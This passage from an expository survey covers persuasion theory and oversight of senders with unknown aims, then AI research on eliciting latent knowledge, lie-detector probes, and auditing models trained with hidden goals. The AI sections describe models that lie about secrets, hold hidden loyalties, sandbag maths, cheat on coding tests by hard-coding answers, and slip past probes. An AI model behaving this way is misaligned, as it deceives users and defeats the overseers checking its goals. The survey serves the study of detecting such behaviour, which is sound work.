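Adding an amount that depends only on the facts to the sender's payoffs doesn't change the choice data either. An analyst may learn from the verdicts that the prosecutor wants convictions, but not whether he would rather live in a city with fewer guilty people. If the overseer never makes a decision that could have been optimal for her, the analyst can sometimes put an upper limit on the sender's gain from it, but not on the sender's loss. If a decision wasn't optimal for the overseer under any beliefs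 in any of the menus, the data reveal nothing about the sender's stake in it. An overseer considering a new option therefore can't rely on past decisions to learn what the sender would gain from it.

The test also needs unusually detailed data. The analyst must know the true state in every case and see many decisions from the same menu by people with the same known preferences and priors. Real decisions contain errors that the theory leaves out. Mensch reports that applications of such data outside the laboratory are extremely limited, but suggests news websites as a possible application. A company with a political slant chooses which stories to cover and how to word their headlines, and researchers could track which links each reader follows.

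With less data, the analyst can answer only simpler questions. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, consider an analyst who sees how often a decision maker takes each action but not in which states. They show when those frequencies are consistent with the decision maker having learned something before acting. In the prosecutor's setting, no information could produce a conviction rate above 60%. At a rate of 30%, the judge could be convicting exactly the guilty defendants or a group of whom only half are guilty. Mensch points out that this approach tests whether the decision maker uses information well, but not how that information was generated.

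### Friendly and hostile senders behind the same decisions

In the prosecutor's setting, we can work out every sender that fits a given set of verdicts. Let x be the sender's gain from a conviction rather than an acquittal when the defendant is guilty, and y the sender's gain when the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor has x = 1 and y = 1, while a sender who shares the judge's payoffs has x = 1 and y = −1.

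A sender behind the prosecutor's verdicts could have revealed everything instead. It would still have secured the 300 convictions of guilty defendants but not the 300 convictions of innocent ones, so the verdicts fit only if y is zero or more. The sender must also do better than by silence, which requires x + y to be positive. Similar comparisons give the other rows:

| The judge | Senders that fit | Examples |
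|---|---|---|
| Convicts exactly the guilty | x > 0 and y ≤ 0 | A friend of the judge |
| Convicts the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | y ≥ 0 and x + y > 0 | The prosecutor |
| Acquits everyone | x ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 0 | Someone who always wants acquittals, or an enemy who wants every verdict to be wrong |

A sender who wants the guilty convicted and does not care about the innocent (y = 0) fits both of the first two rows. Otherwise, the verdicts distinguish the friend from the prosecutor, but only for an observer who knows that the sender could have revealed everything. As with calibrated forecasts, an honest sender with a poorer test would leave the same record as the prosecutor.

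With more than two decisions, full revelation can be optimal for senders with very different aims. In another of Mensch's examples, restated here, a regulator bans a product if the probability that it is safe is below 1/3, approves it above 2/3 and orders a further review in between. The sender gets 1 from a ban or an approval and 0 from a review. At a prior of 0.5, silence would lead to a review, while revealing everything always avoids one. Full revelation is therefore optimal for this sender, who does not care whether the product is safe, as it is for a sender who shares the regulator's aims. But the sender who does not care about safety would do equally well by moving the probability only to 1/3 or 2/3, so it has no reason to prefer full revelation.

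A different prior would distinguish the two senders. If the product is safe with probability only 0.2, the regulator bans it if given no further information, and the indifferent sender has no reason to report anything. The friend would still reveal the facts, because the regulator would want to approve the product if it were safe.

The lobbying example in *Bayesian Persuasion* is more troubling for the analyst, because even an extremely biased sender may disclose everything. A politician chooses a policy between 0 and 1 and wants it to equal the state ω. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a target above 1, and each loses the square of the policy's distance from their ideal. When α is above one half, full disclosure is the lobbyist's only optimal rule, however extreme the target, so an analyst who sees it learns nothing about ω*. Like the biased sender in Crawford and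 Sobel's model, the lobbyist cannot raise the policy on average. He can only influence how closely it follows the facts, and he wants it to follow them to some extent.

Limiting the politician's options would expose the bias. Suppose α = 0.6, ω* = 2, and the state is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The lobbyist's ideal policies are then 1.4 and 0.8. If the politician can choose any policy, the lobbyist discloses everything. If she can choose only 0 or 1, he prefers 1 in both states, and his best rule is the prosecutor's, which gets him a policy of 1 in 60% of cases. A lobbyist with no bias would disclose everything in both cases. The biased lobbyist does the politician no harm when she can choose any policy, and by the definition used here his reports are then not manipulative, but he would manipulate her if she could choose only 0 or 1.

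### Reports that someone may have tampered with

So far the sender has had to follow its announced rule. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) lets the sender replace the report with some probability. In the paper's example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The bank may resist her pressure and issue the report as designed, or give in and issue whatever message she likes. The firm knows how likely each is but cannot tell which has happened.

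The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, 0 if it is at most 1/4, and 1 in between. If the bank is fully independent, the leader chooses a report that is right three times out of four. The firm invests 2 after good news and 1 after bad news, but its expected profit is no higher than without a report.

If the bank is independent only two thirds of the time, the firm would no longer make the large investment after good news from that report, because the leader would also send good news whenever she could interfere. So she commissions a fully accurate report. Over 600 cases, the bank issues 400 genuine reports, half of them good news, and the leader sends good news in the other 200. The firm hears good news 400 times, and the economy is good in 300 of those cases, just enough for it to make the large investment.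 The same arithmetic applies in the project example, where the overseer stops approving projects once more than a third of senders are biased.

| Probability that the bank is independent | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm does best when it has some doubt about the bank, because the leader then has to make the official report more informative to keep good news believable. The firm still cannot identify the tampered reports, which make up half of the good news it hears. Once independence falls below two thirds, even a fully accurate official report would not justify a large investment, and the leader cannot improve on conveying nothing.

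Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a sudden collapse of this kind occurs at some prior and some level of credibility, unless the sender would get its best possible outcome even if the receiver knew the facts. The collapse rarely occurs at full credibility, so results that assume commitment usually still hold when there is a small chance of tampering. These results describe the sender's best equilibrium and assume that the overseer knows the probability of tampering. A firm that overestimated the bank's independence would make large investments that the evidence did not justify.

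### What an overseer gains from knowing the sender's aim

An overseer who knows what the sender wants can skip the analyst's problem, but this knowledge may not improve its decisions. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) studies a researcher who discloses accurate but incomplete data to a policymaker. The policymaker has no prior probabilities and chooses the option with the best worst case across the possibilities that fit the data.

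In Rosenthal's example, here scaled to 100 patients, the policymaker must decide whether to treat everyone or no one. Patients belong to two groups, and within each group treatment is unrelated to how well a patient would have done with or without it. The full data are:

| | Recovered without treatment | Recovered with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Group 2 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
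| Both groups | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Half of all patients belong to group 2, so 25% would recover if nobody received treatment and 12.5% if everyone did. A policymaker with the full data declines to treat. If the researcher discloses only the bottom row, the policymaker cannot rule out that the untreated patients all came from one half of the population and that nobody in the other half would recover without treatment. The worst-case recovery rate is then 5% without treatment and, by the same reasoning, 10% with it, so the policymaker chooses treatment.

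The researcher can get the same result by hiding much less. Suppose she discloses everything except how many of the ten untreated patients in group 2 recovered. The policymaker can calculate that 12.5% of patients recover with treatment, but the rate without treatment might be zero, so the policymaker again chooses treatment. Rosenthal proves that in treatment problems of this type, the researcher can always get the choice she wants by hiding a single dimension of the data.

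Knowing that the researcher wants treatment doesn't help the policymaker either. She could have hidden those ten outcomes and obtained treatment whether all, some or none of the patients had recovered, so her choice of what to hide is consistent with any number of recoveries among them. Rosenthal shows that whenever a researcher can secure any option she likes, some optimal disclosure has this property.

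The result depends heavily on how the policymaker treats missing data. This researcher benefits most when the policymaker assumes the worst about untreated patients, even though that assumption sounds cautious. A policymaker who suspected the researcher of hiding recoveries, and assumed that at least three of the ten had recovered, would decline to treat. Rosenthal also finds that the result can fail for a policymaker who minimises the largest possible regret and may assign treatments at random. Trial registration and analysis plans fixed in advance instead either limit what the researcher can hide or reveal departures from the plan.

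Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, use Bayesian persuasion to put an upper limit on what an overseer can gain from a sender whose objective is known and misaligned. In their model, an AI system knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions. A human user wants to answer as many as possible correctly, while the system wants the user to answer "yes" as often as possible. With one question, this is the prosecutor's problem, and the user gains nothing. The user also gains nothing with any number of questions whose answers are independent, because the system can apply the prosecutor's method to each separately.

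Linked answers make that harder, and the user may then gain. If the user would get R₀ of the n answers right on average without advice, a system that follows its own best rule raises that average to at most (n + R₀)/2. The advice can therefore remove at most half of the user's expected errors. Since R₀ is at least n/2, the user's accuracy rises by at most a factor of 3/2.

The proof uses a reporting rule that the system can always use. The system draws a second set of answers at random from the prior and tells the user that one of the two sets is the truth, without saying which. The user then answers "yes" to every question where either set has a "yes", because the probability of "yes" is at least one half. The system's best rule must produce at least as many "yes" answers as this one, and more "yes" answers lower the limit on how many answers the user can get right.

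Yachbes and Tardos also construct a case with six questions in which the user gets 3.1 answers right without advice and 3.9 under one of the system's optimal rules. The tightest general limit on the improvement is therefore a factor between 39/31 (about 1.26) and 3/2.

But this example depends on a tie. The system gets five "yes" answers on average under that rule, and it would also get five by saying nothing, because five of the questions have a prior probability of exactly one half and the model lets the user answer "yes" in such cases. The user gains only if the system happens to choose the rule that is best for the user from those that serve the system equally well. If the system informed the user only when it strictly gained by doing so, as Mensch assumes, it would stay silent here and leave the user with 3.1.

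## Trained AI systems: when two objectives produce the same answers

Yachbes and Tardos assume that the user knows the AI system's payoffs. In practice, nobody writes down a trained system's payoffs. Developers reward some answers and penalise others, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it earns high rewards. The system ends up with whatever objective this process produces. If two objectives would have earned the same rewards, the training record does not show which one the system has.

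### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system may know things that its developers cannot check. A drone's software, for example, may work out the shape of an obstacle from laser readings that mean nothing to the person watching them. In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu used the name "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of training a capable system to report honestly what it believes, even about facts that are latent, or hidden, for the people who ask.

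Developers can base training feedback only on what they observe, so they cannot reward a true answer to a question they cannot settle. A scoring rule does not help, because it can be applied only once the outcome is known, and developers want honest answers even when nobody will ever learn the outcome.

An honest answer gives the system's best guess, so it can be untrue. Rewarding true answers might still produce honest ones, and Friedl and colleagues explain why with the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee earns a reward for every call that a video review later confirms, he does best by making the call he thinks is most likely correct, which is the honest one. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a system is capable enough and its information settles the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. A natural plan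 is therefore to reward true answers to the questions developers can check and hope that the system stays honest on the others.

### The code checker

In the paper's main example, developers train a system to predict whether code is correct, using snippets that a human engineer has labeled. The developers then want to use the system on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

The system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say about it. Friedl and colleagues call a system of the second kind an evaluation simulator. Suppose there are 1,000 training snippets, and 100 of them may cause the engineer trouble:

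| The engineer's labels | Honest answers marked correct | Simulator's answers marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on the 100 snippets with a timing fault | 900 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 100 snippets at random | 900 | 900 |

In the second row, the engineer's mistakes are learnable, because a system that recognises timing faults can predict that she will miss them. Its best guess about her label then differs from its best guess about the code, and if it answers honestly, it earns 100 fewer rewards. The first theorem generalises this result. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer even when it knows that answer is wrong. The proof assumes that the system's answers do not change the facts it is asked about.

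Random mistakes are less harmful. In the third row, the system cannot predict which labels will be wrong, so its best prediction of each label is still the truth, and the two systems give identical answers. An overseer who wants honest reports should therefore worry more about a few consistent errors than about the same number of random ones.

The second theorem concerns the first row, where the engineer never errs. One objective rewards the system for matching the truth and the other for matching the engineer. Because she is always right in training, the same answers are best for both, and the training situations are ambiguous between the two objectives. If she would err somewhere outside training, the objectives reward different answers there. An honest system reports the subtle fault, while an evaluation simulator calls the code correct. Labelling a million more snippets of the same kind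 would not help, because both systems would get all of them right.

An evaluation simulator does not necessarily benefit from the code being approved. It reports what the engineer would have concluded on her own, so its reports are accurate only when she would have been right without them. The wrong reports are dishonest, but by the definition used here they are manipulative only if the system also gains from the decision that follows.

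### What the theorems rule out

The second theorem covers training methods that are indifferent between equally capable systems, meaning that, for all the developers know, the method may produce any of them. If the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training, no such method is sure to produce an honest system, even with perfect feedback.

The theorem does not rule out honest systems, and it does not give the probability that training will produce one. It does not apply to a method that is not indifferent, perhaps because the developers also use information about the system's internal workings or have good evidence that the method favours honest systems. It also does not apply to evaluators who would be right in every situation the system could meet, though few real evaluators qualify.

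The conclusion follows almost immediately if training is indifferent between the two objectives, so the dispute is about whether actual training is indifferent. Training might favour one objective because it is easier to learn, but the theorem does not establish which one. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution. They also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address the further difficulty of questioning a system whose concepts have no human equivalent.

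### Changing what the system stands to gain

One way to tell two objectives apart is to change the situation so that they lead to different actions. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build a test of intention on this idea. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car along with it. If the money were guaranteed, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

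The observer needs to see only how behaviour changes, not the agent's payoffs. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, which left it unclear whether the agent was after the coin or the end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the right, so the coin alone could not explain why it moved that way. An agent that had trained with coins in many places went for the coin instead.

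To apply the test to the project example, the overseer could guarantee that a bad project will be approved whatever the sender reports. A biased sender then neither gains nor loses by calling it "good", so it may keep doing so. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches the agent's actual reasons if the agent always chooses optimally and departs from a baseline, here honest reporting, only for a strict gain. A sender that keeps saying "good" for no gain does not meet the second condition, but a small reward for accuracy in the guaranteed cases would make honest reporting its better choice. The sender must also believe the guarantee, and a system that suspects it is being tested may behave differently.

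Another difficulty is changing only one thing at a time. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, the goal of getting a user to say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped once the user had mentioned bananas, and kept hinting when the user mentioned apples instead, as the test would predict. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added a sentence naming the explosive and saying they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the model recognize what it was translating or give more weight to avoiding harm.

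Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend similar changes to prompts as a way to tell strategy from reflex. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, reflex is the better explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to influence what Alice believes. Smith and colleagues also find that a prompt meant to make a model lie sometimes appears to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is honest.

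### How far past behaviour limits the possibilities

An overseer cannot test every situation in advance, so they may have to predict the system's choices from its past ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much past behaviour reveals about those choices if the system correctly learned the effects of its decisions in training and always chooses what it believes is best.

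In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The developers now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of how the treatments work fit everything the system did and saw in training, but they recommend different treatments for the new patients:

| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
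|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The gap arises because only 40% of the training patients had that blood pressure naturally. All of them did well on B and half did well on A. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would do at that level, so the success rate with the second drug could be from 40% to 100% for B and from 20% to 80% for A. The system may believe B is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40.

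Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision only when some other decision is better under every model that fits the data. In this example, if more than two thirds of the training patients had already had the right blood pressure, with the same pattern of outcomes, B's worst case would beat A's best case. Watching the system in more environments narrows the range, much as data from several menus narrowed the possible payoffs of Mensch's sender. If the system learns that something has changed but the observer doesn't know how it changed, the observer can't use past behaviour to rule out any decision.

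So far the observer has known what the system values. Suppose instead that the system pursues a hidden goal, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that the measure counts as good. The possible range for B's advantage is then wider, running from −64 to +82 points. If the observer can assume nothing about how the hidden goal and the official measure are related, the range is −100 to +100. Behaviour therefore helps to predict a system with hidden payoffs only if the observer already has some grounds for limiting what those payoffs could be.

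### Reading beliefs from a model's internals

The impossibility theorem leaves open whether developers can learn more by looking inside the system. Before a language model produces a word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to distinguish, for instance, lies from honest answers. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

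Probes can have the same ambiguity as trained systems. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those cases could be tracking either. For a model that lied to rivals every time, such a probe scored 0.006 on the rival cases, ranking nearly every pair the wrong way round. A probe fitted to both kinds of case scored 1.000.

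A developer who saw only the first result might conclude that the model no longer represented the truth, even though it was still recoverable. However, fitting the second probe required deceptive cases for which Jayabahu already knew the true answer, and an overseer has no such cases for latent questions. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have found only a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu claims only that the information is recoverable, not that the model believes or uses it.

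Tests on models that researchers trained to hide something have given mixed results. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 such models for *Did you lie?*. One had learned to treat its user as a woman. It used feminine endings when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked. The researchers compared four lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Two probes and a classifier based on the model's answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie. On the models with trained-in secrets, their scores fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65.

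A fourth detector, which read the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. This score overstates the detector's ability, because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed. They point out that testing lie detectors is circular, because researchers can call a statement a lie only if they know what the model believes, and finding that out is already a form of lie detection. Every lie in such a test is therefore one that somebody could detect in some setting. They think lie detectors could plausibly serve as one auditing tool among several, but are far from able to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95% probability".

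Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results with larger probes and a new dataset of 163,016 transcripts. They tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied both a goal it had and goals it did not have. The same words could be a lie from one model and honest from another, so a reader could not tell which from the text alone. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for another two, and 0.63 for the last. The test included only lies that were visible in the model's reasoning, though the probes did not see that reasoning.

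Probing the models' internals added little here. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This simpler method had a median AUROC of 0.913, versus 0.908 for the probe.

Some of the probe's failures occurred when the model had no reason to act on its hidden goal. One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with users on the free plan. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. When the prompt described a free user, it caught only 2% of the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free users, the model may in a sense believe that it has no hidden goal. The model with the score of 0.63 deliberately did badly at maths, and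 its score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of this. Similarly, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model could refuse a question without using its secret, the secret appeared in its activations in only a fraction of runs.

A probe for lies also misses senders who believe what they say. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behave with equal hostility, one that knows it is deceiving people and one that believes it is right. One probe flagged the first model 96% of the time and the second 21%, less often than an ordinary honest model (33%). Another probe flagged the first 100% of the time and the second 0%. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise target only statements that the model believes are false, so their probes are not designed to catch paltering.

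Probes may also respond to something that merely accompanies lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists earlier probes that turned out to track negation, writing style or how probable the text was, and notes that a probe's classifications can reverse when such a feature is reversed. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance to the choice of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples. A single general probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, so an overseer would need to know in advance what type of deception to expect.

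### Searching for the objective itself

An overseer can use a lie detector to check for a goal they have thought to ask about, but they may not know which goal to suspect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI investigator could discover a hidden behaviour without being told what to look for. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of flattering the user, and then trained them not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model.

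With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the strongest training against confession, these tools lowered success by three to four percentage points.

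Part of the problem was interpreting what the tools found. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features picked out the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of such evidence. Their investigator also knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, an advantage a real overseer would lack.

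## Safeguards meant to work whatever the sender wants

An overseer who cannot discover what a sender wants might arrange the exchange so that the sender's aims don't matter. The overseer could ask for evidence, consult rival senders, stage a debate or use a lie detector. With these arrangements, the overseer needs to know less about the sender's payoffs than with cheap talk, but most still require some knowledge of them.

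### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose a sender holds a certificate that grades a product from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The sender can show the certificate or stay silent, but cannot forge one. The overseer wants to choose a number as close as possible to the grade, and the sender wants that number to be as high as possible.

If every sender stayed silent, the overseer would choose the average, 3. Senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing their certificates. Silence would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, so the overseer would choose 2, and senders with a 3 would show theirs too. Silence would now mean 1 or 2, so senders with a 2 would show theirs as well. In the end, only senders with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their certificates, so the overseer learns every grade.

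Grossman and Milgrom each published this argument, which economists call unraveling, in 1981. It works however much the sender gains from a higher number, because the overseer only has to assume the worst about anything the sender leaves out. But to know what the worst is, the overseer must know whether the sender wants the number to seem higher or lower. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) identifies this condition in both original papers, where every type of sender strictly prefers to push beliefs in one particular direction.

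Suppose instead that half of all senders want a high number and half want a low one, and the overseer cannot tell them apart. There is now an equilibrium in which the overseer responds to silence with 3. Senders who want a high number show a 4 or a 5 and hide a 1 or a 2, while those who want a low number do the opposite. The hidden grades average 3, so this response is correct on average. Across all grades, shown and hidden, the overseer's mean squared error is 1, compared with 2 if it had no evidence.

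If the overseer kept treating silence as a 1, senders who want a low number would never show a certificate, and the overseer would choose 1 for all of them. Its mean squared error would rise to 3, so it would do better to ignore the certificates and always choose 3.

Even when the direction is clear, unraveling can stop early. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists two long-established reasons: disclosure may be costly, and the overseer may not know whether the sender has any information to disclose. If disclosure is costly, the size of the stake matters again. If showing the certificate costs 12, a sender with a 2 who values each extra grade at 10 would rather be taken for a 1 than pay, but one who values each grade at 100 would pay. An overseer who doesn't know the stake cannot tell whether a silent sender has a 1 or a 2 that was not worth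 certifying.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out another exception. The argument requires a decision that responds to every small improvement in quality, but many decisions are yes or no. Suppose the overseer approves a product if its expected grade is at least 3.5. Senders with any grade from 2 to 5 could prove only that their grade is "at least 2". The average of those grades is 3.5, so the overseer approves them all, although it would have refused a 2 or a 3 if it had known the grade. Senders with a 4 or a 5 have no reason to prove more, because they get approval anyway. The overseer can prevent this by treating every vague statement as the worst case it allows, but then the overseer again has to know which case is worst.

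### When the sender could lean either way

When the overseer doesn't know which way the sender is biased, the amount of harm depends on what the sender can prove. *Consulting an Expert with Potentially Conflicting Preferences* (Lanzi and Mathis, 2007) studies an expert who can suppress evidence in favour of a project but cannot exaggerate it. Suppose the evidence is a score from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and the overseer wants to approve the project if its expected score is at least 5.

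If the expert is keener to approve projects than the overseer and would accept any score from 3 up, the overseer can refuse unless it sees proof of at least a 5. The expert then proves every score of 5 or more, and the overseer always decides correctly. If the expert is less keen and wants approval only from 8 up, it can report a 1 whenever the score is 7 or less. Those scores average 4, so the overseer refuses and misses projects that scored 5, 6 or 7. The result is the same as if the overseer had let the expert decide. The evidence is equally checkable in both cases, but it constrains only an expert who wants to exaggerate.

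*Information transmission when the sender's preferences are uncertain* (Wolinsky, 2003) analyses a similar kind of evidence when the overseer doesn't know which of two biases the expert has. In the equilibrium, as summarised in *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020), a biased expert whose favourable evidence exceeds a threshold discloses all of it, and all other experts randomise over what to report. Strong proof remains believable, but a modest report may come from an expert with modest evidence or from one who is holding some back.

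Mezzetti's own model gives the sender more freedom by letting it report a range, which must contain the truth. The payoffs are those of Crawford and Sobel. If the overseer knows the sender is biased upward, it chooses the lowest value in any range reported. The sender can then do no better than to make the true value the lowest in its range, so the overseer learns it exactly, however large the bias.

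If a sender may be biased in either direction, two senders with opposite biases can make the same statement. Suppose one knows that the right decision is 40, the other knows that it is 60, and both want 50. Both truthfully report that the answer lies between 40 and 60, and the overseer chooses the midpoint, which is what both wanted. Mezzetti calls this use of true statements full manipulation.

The damage depends on how evenly the possible biases are spread around zero. Mezzetti's formulas for biases that are equally likely within a range, and for facts that could lie anywhere on a very long scale, give the following results:

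| Possible biases | Average distance of the decision from the truth | Senders who get exactly what they want |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 5.0 | All |
| −6 to 14 | 1.8 | 37% |
| 0 to 20 | 0 | Only the unbiased |

The overseer does better as the average bias rises from 0 to 4 to 10 down the table. Mezzetti concludes that decision makers should look for highly biased experts, because their disclosures are easier to interpret, while experts should try to hide their bias. This reverses the result for cheap talk, where hiding the direction of the bias could improve communication. Before investigating a sender's leanings, an overseer therefore needs to consider whether the sender can prove any of its claims.

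Gao (2024), in *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, reaches a similar conclusion for a sender who can only show or withhold a single piece of evidence. When the sender's bias could run in either direction, every kind of sender, with at most one exception, withholds some findings. What they withhold depends on how strongly they respond to the facts. Senders who respond as strongly as the overseer share big news but leave out small details that go against them. Senders who respond much less withhold big news, because the overseer would react to it more than they want. A silent sender might therefore be withholding a minor detail or a major finding, depending on preferences the overseer cannot see.

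### Adding more senders

An old remedy is to consult people on both sides. In the certificate example, the overseer could hear from two senders who both know the grade, one who wants a high number and one who wants a low one. The first would show a grade of 4 or 5, and the second would show a 1 or 2. More generally, all the information comes out if, whatever the facts are, some sender wants the overseer to know them, a condition Gentzkow and Kamenica trace to Milgrom and Roberts.

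The overseer doesn't need to know which sender is which, but it needs reason to think that both kinds are present. If each sender is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, two senders will lean the same way half the time, so the mean squared error falls from 1 with one sender to 0.5 with two. It halves again with each further sender, reaching about 0.06 with five. If all five always lean the same way, perhaps because they have the same employer, the error stays at 1. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, similarly find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and knows the parties' preferences, and is not generally sufficient when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

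*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence directly reduces a sender's payoff, under some conditions each sender reveals less if it expects others to reveal more, and adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off. When concealing or falsifying evidence reduces the payoff instead, senders encourage each other to reveal more.

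Consulting rival experts can also help when they can't prove their claims. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that two biased experts who both know the facts can reveal them completely if the question has two dimensions. Suppose a city must set budgets for roads and schools. One adviser wants to spend 3 million more on roads than is best for the city but agrees with the city about schools. The other wants to spend 3 million more on schools but agrees with the city about roads. The city asks each adviser only about the budget on which that adviser agrees with the city, so neither has a reason to lie.

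The same method works when an adviser's bias involves both budgets. If an adviser's loss depends only on how far the decision is from the adviser's ideal, the adviser has no reason to shift the decision at right angles to its bias, so the overseer lets each adviser's report move the decision only in that direction. Two advisers whose biases lie along different lines can together determine both budgets. As with unraveling, the size of each bias doesn't matter.

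But the overseer must know the direction of the sender's bias precisely enough to ask the right question. Suppose the adviser whom the city asks about schools secretly also wants an extra million for them. If the city takes the report at face value, the adviser will overstate the schools budget by a million. A city that knew about this preference could ask about a different combination of the two budgets. If the city only suspects such a preference, the report is again cheap talk from a sender with an unknown bias, and the adviser will not fully reveal what they know.

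### Competition among AI advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of rival senders to AI. A person talks to several AI systems, each misaligned in its own way. As Yachbes and Tardos summarise the main result, the person can do about as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned system if their utility is close to a weighted mix of the systems' utilities. This condition is much weaker than requiring good motives, because no single system has to be aligned.

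The project example illustrates the condition. The overseer gains 1 from approving a good project and loses 3 from approving a bad one. One adviser gains 3 when the overseer approves a good project and 1 when it approves a bad one, so this adviser wants every project approved. Another loses 1 when the overseer approves a good project and 7 when it approves a bad one, so this adviser wants none approved. Their average payoff is still the same as the overseer's, a gain of 1 for a good project and a loss of 3 for a bad one.

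Now suppose the second adviser is a competitor who loses 1 when the overseer approves a good project, but only 0.1 when it approves a bad one. No weighted mix of the two advisers' payoffs gains from good projects and loses from bad ones, so the guarantee no longer applies. Both versions of the second adviser oppose every approval, so an overseer who knew only that one adviser always favors approval and the other always opposes it would not know whether the guarantee applied.

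The condition therefore concerns payoffs that the overseer cannot see. Using more varied systems makes it more likely to hold, but the overseer cannot conclude from different names or developers that the systems' payoffs differ in the right way. If all the systems gain from the same kind of bad decision, every mix of their payoffs also rewards it.

The result also assumes that the systems reach an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite Hossain and colleagues (2024), who prove that with several independent persuaders, even finding one sender's best response is computationally intractable in general. Real systems might settle on some other behaviour, which the result does not cover.

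### Proofs that hold against any prover

Interactive proofs, from computer science, provide a guarantee that does not depend on the sender's payoffs. A prover tries to convince a less powerful verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions the prover cannot predict.

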